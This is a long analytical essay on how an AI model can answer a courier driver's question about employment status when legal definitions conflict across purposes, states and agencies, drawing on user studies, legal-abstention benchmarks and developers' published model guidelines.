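This answer is the shortest of the three and the only one the driver can act on. It also helps people who leave out the facts of their case, as they often do. In a Czech experiment described in *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025), 1,252 users of a legal group's website put 3,847 questions to GPT-4, and about 70% of these contained no facts about the user's case. An assistant can ask for the missing facts, but a conditional answer still helps someone who never replies.

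The form works less well in Arizona, where the condition is something the driver can't check. The result depends on which reading a court will adopt, so the answer needs the legal weight of each reading as well:

> Federal law governs your overtime claim, and no binding ruling settles how to weigh the factors that separate employees from contractors. If a court puts control and the chance of profit first, you are very likely a contractor. If it gives no factor priority, your years with one company could make you an employee. The Labor Department gave no factor priority in 2024 and put control and the chance of profit first in 2026, but neither position binds the court.

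### A statute and a blog

Critics of two-sided answers worry most about false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses the term for presenting an established scientific finding and a fringe rejection of it as comparably credible. The legal equivalent is to present a blog post arguing that all couriers are contractors as comparable in authority to California's Labor Code.

Sorensen and colleagues accept that a badly drawn window would produce false balance. They suggest stating how much support each answer has, but note that models struggle to do this. It is somewhat easier in law, because whether a text is a statute, a ruling, agency guidance or a blog is a matter of public record, even though a model may be badly calibrated when it puts a probability on each reading. The blog post that contradicts the Labor Code falls outside the window because no court could adopt its reading,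 so it doesn't need a low score.

Relying on readers to discount the blog is risky. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports studies of disagreements about scientific claims, in which a source's expertise influenced people much more than its vested interests did. If lawyers for courier companies wrote the blog, a driver might notice that they are lawyers but overlook that the companies pay them.

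Models may be less prone to false balance than critics expect, at least in science. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* tested three open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution, and their answers did not shift toward false balance when users sounded skeptical. But the consensus on those subjects is well known, and will have appeared in training data far more often than part B of California's test.

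### What readers do with two sides

A longer answer with two results may also leave people unable to act. Experiments from 2026 give this worry some support, though none used legal questions.

People seem to like balanced answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues such as abortion and gun control. Each person rated four answers without knowing which model wrote them or how. On a scale from 0 to 1, one-sided answers scored about 0.75 with people who shared the view and below 0.5 with people who opposed it. An answer with a short paragraph for each side scored 0.68 with the more conservative side and 0.69 with the more liberal one. Participants rarely disliked the balanced answers, but those who did complained more often than usual about unclear writing and false "both-sides-ism".

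The issues in that study depend on values, and people who approve of an answer may still make a bad decision. A driver could be pleased with a misleading answer, much like Cauble's respondents who were confident but mistaken.

Conflict between sources also leaves some people feeling underinformed. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants read AI summaries alongside user reviews. When the two agreed, 89.3% reported having enough information, compared with 80.6% when they conflicted.

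Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, measured how accurately people made decisions after reading advice from AI. They asked 348 people, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, to make 50 predictions each, such as whether a person with a given job and education earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a prediction, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then made a final choice. The advisers were simple prediction programs, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. On the income task, three advisers raised average accuracy to 73.7%, from 70.6% with one. Five advisers did not significantly improve accuracy over one.

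The panels' disagreements help to explain why. The table gives the averages for the income task with five advisers.

| | All five agree | Four to one | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person starts out wrong and switches to a correct majority | 99% | 80% | 31% |
| Person starts out right and resists a wrong majority | 20% | 51% | 68% |
| Confidence before and after advice (0 to 6) | 4.16 to 4.59 | 3.65 to 3.87 | 3.79 to 3.17 |

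When all five advisers agreed on a wrong answer, most people who had been right switched to it. A near-even split among the advisers prevented this but also stopped others from taking good advice. Accuracy rose in all three of the study's tasks after a four-to-one split, but in none of them after a three-to-two split.

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that systems should organize disagreement so that people can compare the reasons, for example by drawing attention to the minority view, instead of showing opinions side by side. This counts against the unranked list. It counts less against telling the Arizona driver about both readings, because every prediction in the experiment had a right answer, whereas nobody yet knows how a court would weigh the driver's facts. The driver should be less confident after learning that.

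Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, and a third saw shading on the most uncertain words. The fourth group saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own uncertainty score. Of the four formats, the diagram is the closest to setting out a disagreement.

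No format reliably improved accuracy. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more. The diagram made people less confident in their own answers, and they searched the web and opened the supplied links less often. They seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. A driver who reads a neat case for each side could likewise assume the assistant has found everything that matters.

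Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase about uncertainty did. So "I found no binding ruling on this" may work better than "the law is unclear", and the driver also learns what to look for.

Defenders of two-sided answers can also reply that a person may still be able to act while the question is open. Whichever reading the court adopts, the Arizona driver should keep records of hours and routes, and should know that the usual deadline for a federal overtime claim is two years. Adding these two points makes the answer slightly longer but easier to use.

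Length is already a problem. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that the training and prompting methods that make models more helpful also push them toward longer answers that combine material from several possible replies. Including more views is useful only if the assistant also leaves out those that don't apply.

### Hedging where the law is settled

An assistant that has learned to present several views may do so even when only one is right. If it tells the Sacramento driver that "sources differ" on California overtime, he or she may hesitate to pursue a strong claim. Gur-Arieh and colleagues and Sorensen and colleagues both reserve answers with several views for questions that have no single established correct answer, so neither group would defend that reply.

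But the assistant can't know that the Arizona case is open until it has done the same legal work it would do to find a single definition where the law provides one. An assistant that lists every view because it skipped that work presents its own ignorance as a dispute among the sources.

*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* distinguishes disagreement among people or data sources from a known gap in knowledge. It also describes an experiment in which college students read news articles about cancer research and rated scientists who admitted the limits of their own studies as more trustworthy and no less expert. An assistant that can't find the California rule should likewise say so. If it does find the rule, it should tell the driver "you are an employee" without adding the Labor Department's 2026 reading.

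## The case for deferring to an agency, a lawyer or the user

An assistant that finds two readings of a law can also leave the choice to someone else. People call this deferring, but the word covers four different acts. Take the Arizona driver, who bids a price for each route but has worked for one company for years. The four acts would give four different replies to "Am I an employee?":

- **Adopting the agency's reading:** "Probably not, because the Labor Department puts control and the chance of profit first."
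- **Sending the person to a lawyer:** "An employment lawyer can tell you."
- **Asking what the answer is for:** "Is this about overtime, taxes or something else?"
- **Abstaining:** "I can't say, because I found no binding ruling on how to weigh the factors."

### Adopting the agency's reading

The best reason to adopt an agency's reading is that the agency often decides what happens next, since most disputes about pay or taxes end without a judge. If the Arizona driver complains to the Labor Department, an investigator who follows the department's reading decides whether to pursue the company. A driver who will never sue has much less reason to care how a court would weigh the factors.

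An agency also has experience that an assistant lacks. Its staff have seen how companies arrange work and how they describe those arrangements afterward, and they can ask the company for its side. For federal employment taxes, the driver can file Form SS-8 with the IRS, free of charge, and the agency will gather facts and decide whether the driver is an employee. The decision often takes six months or more, and it doesn't settle a claim for overtime.

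But the agency's reading may be wrong. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham*, two sales representatives for a drug company claimed overtime under the federal wage statute. The Labor Department supported them, arguing that the statute's exemption for outside salespeople didn't cover people who only promote drugs to doctors. In 2012 the Supreme Court found that argument unpersuasive and ruled 5–4 for the company. An assistant that had adopted the department's reading would have told drug sales representatives that their employers owed them overtime.

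That was twelve years before *Loper Bright*, and judges now have even less reason to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The department has also changed its position more than once, so an assistant that always adopted the latest reading would keep changing its answer to the Arizona driver.

The assistant can avoid most of this by reporting the agency's reading without adopting it. "The Labor Department would probably treat you as a contractor" helps a driver who is deciding whether to file a complaint, and it stays true even if a court later disagrees with the department.

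### Sending the person to a lawyer

A lawyer can find facts that the client doesn't know are relevant. A driver who delivers bread may never mention the bread to a chatbot, but a lawyer would read the contract and ask what the driver delivers. A lawyer can also file the claim before the deadline. A client who loses money through a lawyer's careless advice can sue for malpractice, while someone who acts on a chatbot's mistake usually bears the loss.

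Confidentiality is another reason to defer to a lawyer. What a client tells a lawyer in order to get legal advice is generally privileged, so the other side can't demand it in court. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal trial judge in New York, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that this privilege did not cover a criminal defendant's exchanges with the chatbot Claude. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but a driver who types "I turn down parcels all the time and drive for two other companies" may be creating evidence for the courier company's defense.

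The obvious objection is that telling people to ask a lawyer doesn't help the many who can't get one. In *The Justice Gap* (2022), the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Such people already turn to AI, as the Czech legal group found when users asked GPT-4 thousands of legal questions.

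The value of the advice therefore depends on what the driver wants to do. Under the federal wage statute, an employer who loses must pay the worker's reasonable legal fees, so a lawyer may take an overtime case without charging the driver up front. No such rule helps a self-employed driver with a simple tax return, and the lawyer's bill could exceed the tax at stake. In California, the driver can file a wage claim with the state's Labor Commissioner without a lawyer or a fee. An assistant with this information should mention that option before suggesting a lawyer.

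A referral also adds little where the law is settled. The Sacramento driver doesn't need a lawyer to learn that a courier company fails part B of California's test, though one may be useful later if the company refuses to pay. A lawyer can help the Arizona driver more, by judging how the local courts are likely to weigh the factors and whether the claim is worth bringing.

### Rules against practicing law without a license

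Developers also have reason to favor referrals for their own legal protection. Every state restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers, with some exceptions. States define "practice of law" differently, but they commonly distinguish general information about the law from advice that applies it to one person's facts. Explaining the ABC test is giving information, but telling the driver "You are an employee" is closer to giving advice. Some states might treat that statement as a violation if a friend without a license made it for a fee.

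These rules are meant to protect people from incompetent advice, and regulators have applied them to software before. In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that helped people fill in legal forms, amounted to unauthorized practice. Within months, the Texas legislature amended the law to exempt software with a conspicuous notice that it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court then lifted the ban. A disclaimer can therefore have legal value to a company in Texas, even if users learn nothing new from it. But legislators had programs like that one in mind, and the exemption less clearly covers a chatbot that composes advice about a person's own case.

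S7263, a bill introduced in the New York Senate in 2025, would make a chatbot's owner liable for a substantive answer that a human could lawfully give only with a license. The owner could not avoid liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine.

In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT had practiced law without a license by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. The insurer was the woman's opponent in that dispute, and it wants compensation for the cost of answering her filings. If such claims succeed, a courier company could have grounds to complain about the help an AI assistant gives its drivers.

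The right to free speech may not protect an assistant's developer from rules against practicing law without a license. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train people without law licenses to give free advice to New Yorkers sued by creditors. In 2022 a trial judge stopped the state from enforcing its rules against Upsolve, on free-speech grounds. In September 2025 a federal appeals court set aside that order and sent the case back because the judge had applied too strict a test to the rules.

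An assistant can often be specific while giving only information, not advice. It can tell the Sacramento driver that people who deliver parcels for a courier company are generally employees under California wage law, because delivery is the company's usual business. This is a general statement about the law, but the driver can easily see that it covers them. Withholding advice does more harm when the answer depends on many facts about one person, as it does under the federal factors. The driver then has the greatest need for someone to apply the law, but a cautious developer is especially reluctant to let the assistant do it.

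### What developers ask of their models

The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has a rule for subjects such as law, medicine and finance. The assistant should give information but no "definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". It should also add a short disclaimer, suggest professional help where appropriate, or do both. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can switch this rule off, but an ordinary user can't. A legal-aid group could therefore offer a more direct assistant than the one the driver finds in ChatGPT.

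OpenAI's examples show that merely referring the user elsewhere also breaks the rule. In one, a user asks whether to buy a certain company's stock. OpenAI rejects a reply that only says the assistant isn't licensed and lists things to consider. The approved reply declines to give direct advice, but says that broad index funds serve most people better and offers to make the case for and against the stock. In another, a user gets dizzy on standing up. The approved reply explains that a brief drop in blood pressure is a typical cause and describes when to see a doctor. Replying "You have orthostatic hypotension", the medical name for that drop, breaks the rule.

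The medical example is a poor match for the driver's question. Many conditions cause dizziness, and only an examination can tell them apart. But once the Sacramento driver says they carry parcels for an ordinary courier company, part B is settled, and few further facts could change the result. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI asks for straightforward answers, without "false neutrality or excessive qualification", where no valid opposing perspective exists. It also counts withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a form of lying. A reply that sent this driver to a lawyer without mentioning part B would break both of these rules and follow the rule on advice poorly.

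OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand what people intend, beyond the specific instructions they receive. The revised document has five main values, and two of them bear on legal questions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and care includes following professional norms and doing work that people can rely on. Neither that report nor Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) mentions a change to the rule on licensed professions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz judged the revision similar to the earlier text in philosophy and practice.

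Anthropic leans further toward answering. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the company describes the help it wants Claude to give as frank and fitted to the person's situation, and it warns against advice shaped by defensive caution. Three of its rules on honesty apply directly to conflicting definitions:

- Claude's confidence should follow the evidence and sound reasoning, even where that puts Claude at odds with an official scientific or government body. This counts against adopting the Labor Department's reading just because the department holds it.
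- Claude should generally avoid deliberately vague answers. It may decline to answer, but it should do so openly. "I found no binding ruling" meets this standard, and "it depends on many factors" usually doesn't.
- Claude may answer within a framework if the context makes the framework clear, as when someone explains what a religious teaching means to believers. Claude can therefore tell a driver who asks how the Labor Department's new rule works, without endorsing the rule.

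The third rule has a risk for legal questions, because the driver may not know which framework the assistant is using. A driver who asked about a tax form may remember "you're self-employed" as a general fact when an overtime dispute comes up a month later. Adding the three words "for federal tax" would reduce that risk.

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character. Under either one, the assistant would give the Sacramento driver much the same reply, stating the result and the reason. The replies to the Arizona driver would differ more. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, the assistant would set out the factors and suggest a lawyer, while Anthropic's approach gives it more room to add which answer the driver's own facts seem to support.

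Neither document shows how a model will behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect its own document. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against such documents. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average but did worse on the rule about regulated advice, which suggests that this rule was harder to follow than most. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4.1, so the score is out of date.

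### Asking the person

The driver knows things that no source contains, such as whether the question is about a tax return or unpaid overtime, so the assistant can remove most of the conflict between definitions by asking one short question. This is the best reason for deferring to the user, and it applies even to an assistant that knows the law perfectly.

The assistant should ask about the purpose and leave the choice of definition to the law. Any driver can answer "Is this about your taxes, unpaid overtime or something else?", but "Which definition of employee do you need?" is a question for a lawyer. The driver's authority extends only to stating the purpose. A driver who wants to file as self-employed doesn't become self-employed by asking the assistant to use the contractor definition. In its 2025 document, OpenAI likewise tells its models not to change a factual answer because the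 user has taken a side.

People may get impatient or leave when an assistant asks them questions. OpenAI's 2025 guidance is to weigh that risk against the harm of a wrong assumption and, before asking, to look for the missing fact in the conversation or in outside sources. In one of its examples, a user asks about colleges in Rochester, which could mean the city in New York or the one in Minnesota. OpenAI prefers a reply that assumes New York and mentions the assumption, since a wrong guess does little harm and the user can easily correct it. But when a user wants help with a Valentine's card, the assistant should ask for details first, because a generic card would be nearly useless.

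The driver's case lies between these examples. A wrong assumption could cost the driver months of overtime pay, and the driver might not notice the mistake, so the assistant has reason to ask. But asking is pointless if every possible reply leads to the same result. If a dispatcher fixes the shifts and the stops, the Sacramento driver is an employee under all three tests, and the assistant can answer at once. It needs to ask only if the driver chooses the days and the route, because the tests then give different results.

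The assistant can also answer and ask in the same message. OpenAI's 2025 guidance recommends attempting the task while telling the user what further information would help. In Mowshowitz's summary of the 2026 revision, a model given an ambiguous request should cover every possibility if it can, and ask for clarification as needed. For the driver, the assistant would give a conditional answer covering overtime and tax, then ask which one they need.

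The revision also warns models against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. An assistant that suspects the driver has a good overtime claim shouldn't answer a question about a tax form with a lecture on wage law. It can mention the possible claim in a sentence and let the driver decide whether to pursue it.

None of this helps the Arizona driver with the hard part, which is the dispute over the federal factors. Replying that the question is about overtime doesn't settle that dispute, and the driver knows less about it than the assistant does.

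### Abstaining when the right source is missing

An assistant should abstain when its sources don't support an answer. The law may be unsettled, as in Arizona, or the assistant may have the wrong documents. A search on the Sacramento driver's question, for example, may miss the ABC test and return only federal sources. An assistant that picks the closest match will then answer confidently from the wrong law. It should notice that the California rule is missing and search again, and if that fails, tell the driver that it couldn't find the rule.

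Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether models notice such gaps using CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions built from American court opinions. When judges cite an earlier case, they often summarize its holding (what that court decided) in parentheses. Each question shows a passage with this summary removed, and the model must pick the right holding from five. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, chosen at random, Demir also replaced the right holding with a similarly worded one from another case, which made "none" the correct answer.

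Six of the ten models were ordinary language models. The other four were decision models, which appeared in September 2026. They are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows seven of the ten. The first column of results gives accuracy on the original five-option questions, and the other two give results for the version with the sixth option.

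| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
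| Jev (decision model) | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Most of the models usually picked a wrong holding when the right one was missing. In one question, a court refused to create a remedy that looked better only in hindsight, and cited an earlier case in support. When the correct holding was removed, all six ordinary language models chose a holding about whether a claim or a remedy came too late. Three of the four decision models correctly answered "none".

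Accuracy on the original questions poorly predicted how often a model would pick a wrong holding when none was right. Gemini 3.8 Flash and pplx-decider were nearly tied in accuracy, but pplx-decider made this mistake far more often. Demir links the tendency to training that rewards guessing.

Caution alone is not a solution either, because a model that always abstained would never cite a wrong case but would be useless. Jev made the fewest wrong picks of the ten, but it also declined to answer about one in four questions that had a right answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an even lower rate of wrong picks, 21.8%, before any extra training, but only because it answered "none" to most questions, including 58.1% of those with a right answer.

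Combining models helped. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option, and sent the other questions to a person. On the 3,720 questions kept for this test, the results were:

| | Gemini alone | Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citation | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Unnecessary review by a person | 3.0% | 12.7% |

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is. Demir scores a system by adding the two error rates, after multiplying the rate of wrong citations by *k*, the number of unnecessary reviews that would be as bad as one wrong citation:

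cost = *k* × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

The second system is better when 9.4*k* + 12.7 is smaller than 18.4*k* + 3.0, which is true for any *k* above about 1.1. Checking is therefore worthwhile if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than an unnecessary review. When Demir set *k* at 10, the best system for most pairs of models sent more than half of all questions to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less.

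The experiment differs from a driver's chat in several ways. The ordinary language models were mostly small and cheap, and Demir ran those that can reason at length on their lowest setting, so the results don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 would do. The models couldn't search for the missing case. They were also given "none of these" as an option, whereas an assistant answering the driver has to think of it unprompted, which is probably harder. Finally, Demir removed the right source artificially, while in practice a source may be present but overruled, or come from the wrong state, as the driver's might.

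The value of *k* also depends on who is asking. When an assistant abstains unnecessarily, a lawyer has to look up the answer. A driver without a lawyer may have no way to do that, and may take "I can't say" to mean that there is no claim. The abstention could then cost the Sacramento driver as much overtime pay as a wrong answer would. Demir leaves the choice of *k* to the lawyer or firm using the tool, but a driver can't set it, so the developer of a public chatbot has to choose for people whose circumstances it doesn't know. The developer can reduce the harm of abstaining by having the assistant add what it does know, such as "I couldn't find California's rule, but the state Labor Commissioner decides wage claims for free."

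## The case for letting the kind of disagreement decide the answer

Each of the three positions so far suits some drivers and fails others. A single definition helps the Sacramento driver and two readings don't. The opposite is true in Arizona, where a single definition misleads the driver. On a fourth view, an assistant should work out why its sources differ and choose the kind of answer on that basis, rather than apply one policy to every conflict.

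Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, argue that when an assistant searches the web and finds conflicting sources, its answer should depend on why they conflict. If someone asks how many people have visited the International Space Station, the search will return different totals because the number keeps rising, and the assistant should give the latest. If someone asks whether humans are fundamentally good or evil, the search will also return pages that disagree, but the newest page is no more likely to be right, so an assistant that handled both questions the same way would get one of them wrong.

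### Five categories and their legal counterparts

Cattan and colleagues sort search results into five categories and assign a response to each. The last column gives the kind of legal disagreement closest to each category.

| Category | Response it calls for | Nearest legal match |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | One direct answer, with no alternatives or doubt | All sources give the same definition |
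| Complementary information | Combine the answers without presenting a debate | Definitions for different purposes or places |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Summarize the debate neutrally | Open disagreement |
| Outdated information | Give the current answer and perhaps mention the old one | Definitions from different periods |
| Misinformation | Ignore the wrong source | A lower-ranking source that gets the law wrong |

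Answers are complementary if one person could accept all of them at once. "Who has the biggest airport?" is an example, because King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia has the most land and Atlanta's airport has the most passengers. "Am I an employee?" is another for the Sacramento driver who chooses the days and the route, because the results for overtime and tax can both be correct. Questions in this category call for a conditional answer. The answers in the Arizona dispute aren't complementary, because a judge can't give priority to control and the chance of profit while giving no factor priority.

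Outdated information is a looser match. Cattan and colleagues want the assistant to prefer the most recent source, but answering a legal question requires the definition in force when the events happened. In early December 2026, preferring the most recent source would even mean choosing a federal rule that isn't yet in effect.

Vagueness also causes problems. The furniture shop's driver falls under "no conflict", which calls for an unhedged answer, even though it is unclear how part B applies.

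### Official guidance that a statute outranks

None of the five categories fits official guidance that is current and sincere but conflicts with a statute. For example, the IRS tool's answer about the aspiring model's artificial teeth contradicted the tax code's rule against deducting cosmetic procedures, so the two weren't complementary. The answer also wasn't out of date or one side of a debate.

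The closest category is misinformation, which Cattan and colleagues define to include inaccurate sources. But the response for misinformation is to ignore the source, which can be bad advice when the source is an agency. Suppose a court holds that the wage statute makes the Arizona driver an employee, contrary to the Labor Department's current reading. The company may still avoid back pay for the time when it relied on that reading in good faith. The driver therefore needs to know what the statute requires, that the department reads it differently, and how that reading could affect the claim.

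The people who labeled the benchmark never used the "other" option, which was available for conflicts that fit no category. Cattan and colleagues take this as a sign that their categories are comprehensive. It is weak evidence that the categories cover legal conflicts, because the questions came from general collections about changing facts, places and controversial topics, where the legal rank of sources seldom matters.

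Other tools for handling conflict have a similar gap. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how models handle conflicting evidence, treats every document as equally reliable. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does consider authority when sources disagree about a fact, but only as one of five scores that a language model assigns, along with recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other documents. The wage statute of 1938 could therefore score lower than this year's fact sheet, which is newer and more specific.

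*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) proposes a better approach to legal search, in which the system stores what the legal system has already settled, including which texts rank higher and which ones a legislature has repealed, instead of judging validity itself. *LawCompass* (2026) describes a legal research system that does some of this. It labels statutes and cases with their level of authority, where that information is available, and instructs the model to cite the higher ones first. This would keep a fact sheet below a statute, but it wouldn't help the Sacramento driver choose between two binding texts.

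### What happened when models classified the conflict

To test their idea, Cattan and colleagues built a benchmark called CONFLICTS from 458 questions, with an average of 9.2 search results for each. Two annotators with training in linguistics independently read the results and chose a category. They then discussed any differences, and a third expert reviewed the outcome. They found no conflict for 161 questions, complementary information for 115, conflicting opinions for 115, outdated information for 62 and misinformation for 5.

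The researchers checked whether the search results supported each answer's sentences, whether the answer contained the correct answer (for questions that had just one), and whether it had the form its category calls for. An answer can be correct and still fail on form. For example, one question asked when the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break* came out. A reply that gave the correct date in April 2017 and then added a wrong date in May failed on form, because it tried to reconcile a true source with a false one. The researchers used a language model to judge form, and it agreed with human judgments on 89 of 100 examples. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) likewise argues that scoring has to depend on the kind of conflict, since some cases call for a balanced summary and others for a firm correction.

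The five models that Cattan and colleagues tested named the category correctly only 53% to 65% of the time. When models answered directly from the search results, 59% to 68% of their answers had the expected form, even though around 90% of their answers to questions with one correct answer contained that answer. Telling the model the true category raised the share with the expected form by about 24 points on average. When the model had to predict the category before answering, the average gain was only 9 points, so classification mistakes removed more than half of the possible benefit.

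The table shows where the gain came from, using the share of answers with the expected form from the best model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before answering.

| Category | No help | Model classifies first | Model told the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
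| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

Nearly all the improvement came on questions where opinions conflict. Without help, the model often strongly favored one viewpoint or gave only one, which is a form of ambiguity collapse. Classifying the conflict first doubled the share of acceptable answers. Open disagreement in law most closely matches conflicting opinions, so the result is encouraging for cases like the Arizona driver's.

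Newer models have since replaced all of those in the experiment. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (October 2026), Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues tested 11 decision models, the type that Demir also used, on 406 questions from the same benchmark. These models named the correct category 50% to 67% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash, an ordinary language model, reached 70%, and letting it reason for longer did not help. Classification has therefore improved only slowly.

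Khatri and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write answers with and without a category. The last three columns show the share of answers that had the expected form.

| Judge | No category | Category that Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted | True category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.9% | 91.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.1% | 89.7% | 96.8% |

Giving the model the true category still raised scores by about 6 or 7 points. Predicted categories helped according to one judge and made no significant difference according to the other. The gains are much smaller than in 2025; the new judges were more generous, which left less room for improvement. A newer model doesn't explain the difference, because the answers came from one that Cattan and colleagues had also used.

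*ConflictRAG* provides some separate support. Wang and colleagues built a system that finds conflicts between documents, sorts them into disputes of fact, changes over time and differences of opinion, and handles each type differently. It correctly answered 71.4% of 500 questions, most of which had planted conflicts. When the researchers removed the sorting step and treated every conflict as a dispute of fact, accuracy fell to 63.5%. Differences of opinion were the hardest type to recognize. The system used GPT-4o-mini, which is also out of date, and a language model graded the answers.

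### Contracts that define a term twice

An assistant can't classify a conflict that it hasn't noticed, and two definitions of a word may be many pages apart. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice flaws of this kind in contracts. They had a language model introduce ten kinds of flaw into real contracts, producing more than 7,500 flawed versions. For one kind, they told the model to give the same term conflicting definitions in different sections. In one example they gave it, "Client" first means anyone who buys the company's services, but a later section limits it to buyers who have held an active contract for at least six months.

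In one test, models had to say whether a contract contained any discrepancy. On commercial contracts with this kind of flaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "yes" for 92% of the altered contracts, but it also answered "yes" for nearly all of the originals. Its overall accuracy was therefore 48%, no better than chance. In a harder test, models had to point to the flawed passages. The table shows the results for the same kind of flaw.

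| Model | Planted conflicts missed | Flagged passages that matched no planted conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 77% |

Giving the models a worked example made little consistent difference. Some of the false alarms may be real flaws, since the original contracts were probably not perfect. The models have also been superseded, so the results can't show how well an assistant would do in late 2026.

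The false alarms are still a useful warning, because a legal text can properly define a word twice, as the federal wage statute does with "employee". An assistant that treats every pair of differing definitions as a conflict would wrongly report a contradiction in the statute. To avoid this, it has to read the clauses that set each definition's scope before deciding whether there is a disagreement to classify.

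### The danger of a wrong label

Critics of this position can object that misclassifying a disagreement makes an answer worse than not classifying it at all. An assistant that hasn't classified the disagreement may write something muddled but partly useful. If it wrongly decides that a source is outdated, it will follow the instructions for outdated sources and give the driver a clear, confident answer of the wrong kind.

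The experiments give this some support. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the conflict before answering, its share of acceptable answers to questions with no conflict fell from 78.4% to 74.7%. Khatri and colleagues found a larger failure when they replaced the single question about the category with five yes-or-no questions. One decision model, Jev, then labeled 89 of 102 conflicting-opinion questions as complementary, because it tended to answer that opposing opinions could all be correct. An assistant that made the same mistake in the Arizona case would tell the driver that both readings of the wage statute are right.

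One reply is that an assistant that doesn't classify the conflict must still choose whether to give one answer or several, and it makes that choice without examining why the sources disagree. Cattan and colleagues' results suggest that this is usually worse. Classifying first lowered their best model's score by 3.7 points on questions with no conflict and raised it by 37.1 points on questions with conflicting opinions, while scores in the other categories barely changed. Classifying therefore improved the overall result as long as there was more than about one question with conflicting opinions for every ten with no conflict. The benchmark had seven for every ten. Drivers' questions may include far fewer, since most legal conflicts are only apparent, and the calculation also assumes that every error does equal harm.

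A better reply is that the assistant can get help when it is unsure of the category. Khatri and colleagues sent each decision model's least confident quarter of questions to Gemini 3.8 Flash. For 8 of the 11 models, the combination was about as accurate as Gemini alone, at 25% to 37% of the cost. (With only 406 questions, the test could have missed a difference of a few points.)

The driver's question shows how far these replies go. The table lists some wrong labels and the answers that might follow.

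| Situation | Right category | Wrong label | Answer the driver might get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacramento driver with free choice of days and route | Complementary information | Conflicting opinions | "Sources disagree about drivers like you." |
| The same driver | Complementary information | Outdated information | "The newest federal rule suggests you're a contractor." |
| Arizona driver with an overtime claim | Conflicting opinions | Outdated information | "The 2026 reading replaced the 2024 one, so you're a contractor." |
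| Sacramento driver, but the search missed California's test | None, because the governing source is missing | No conflict | "You're a contractor." |

The assistant can protect the Sacramento driver fairly easily by explaining what purpose each definition serves. If it does that, what it calls the disagreement doesn't matter much.

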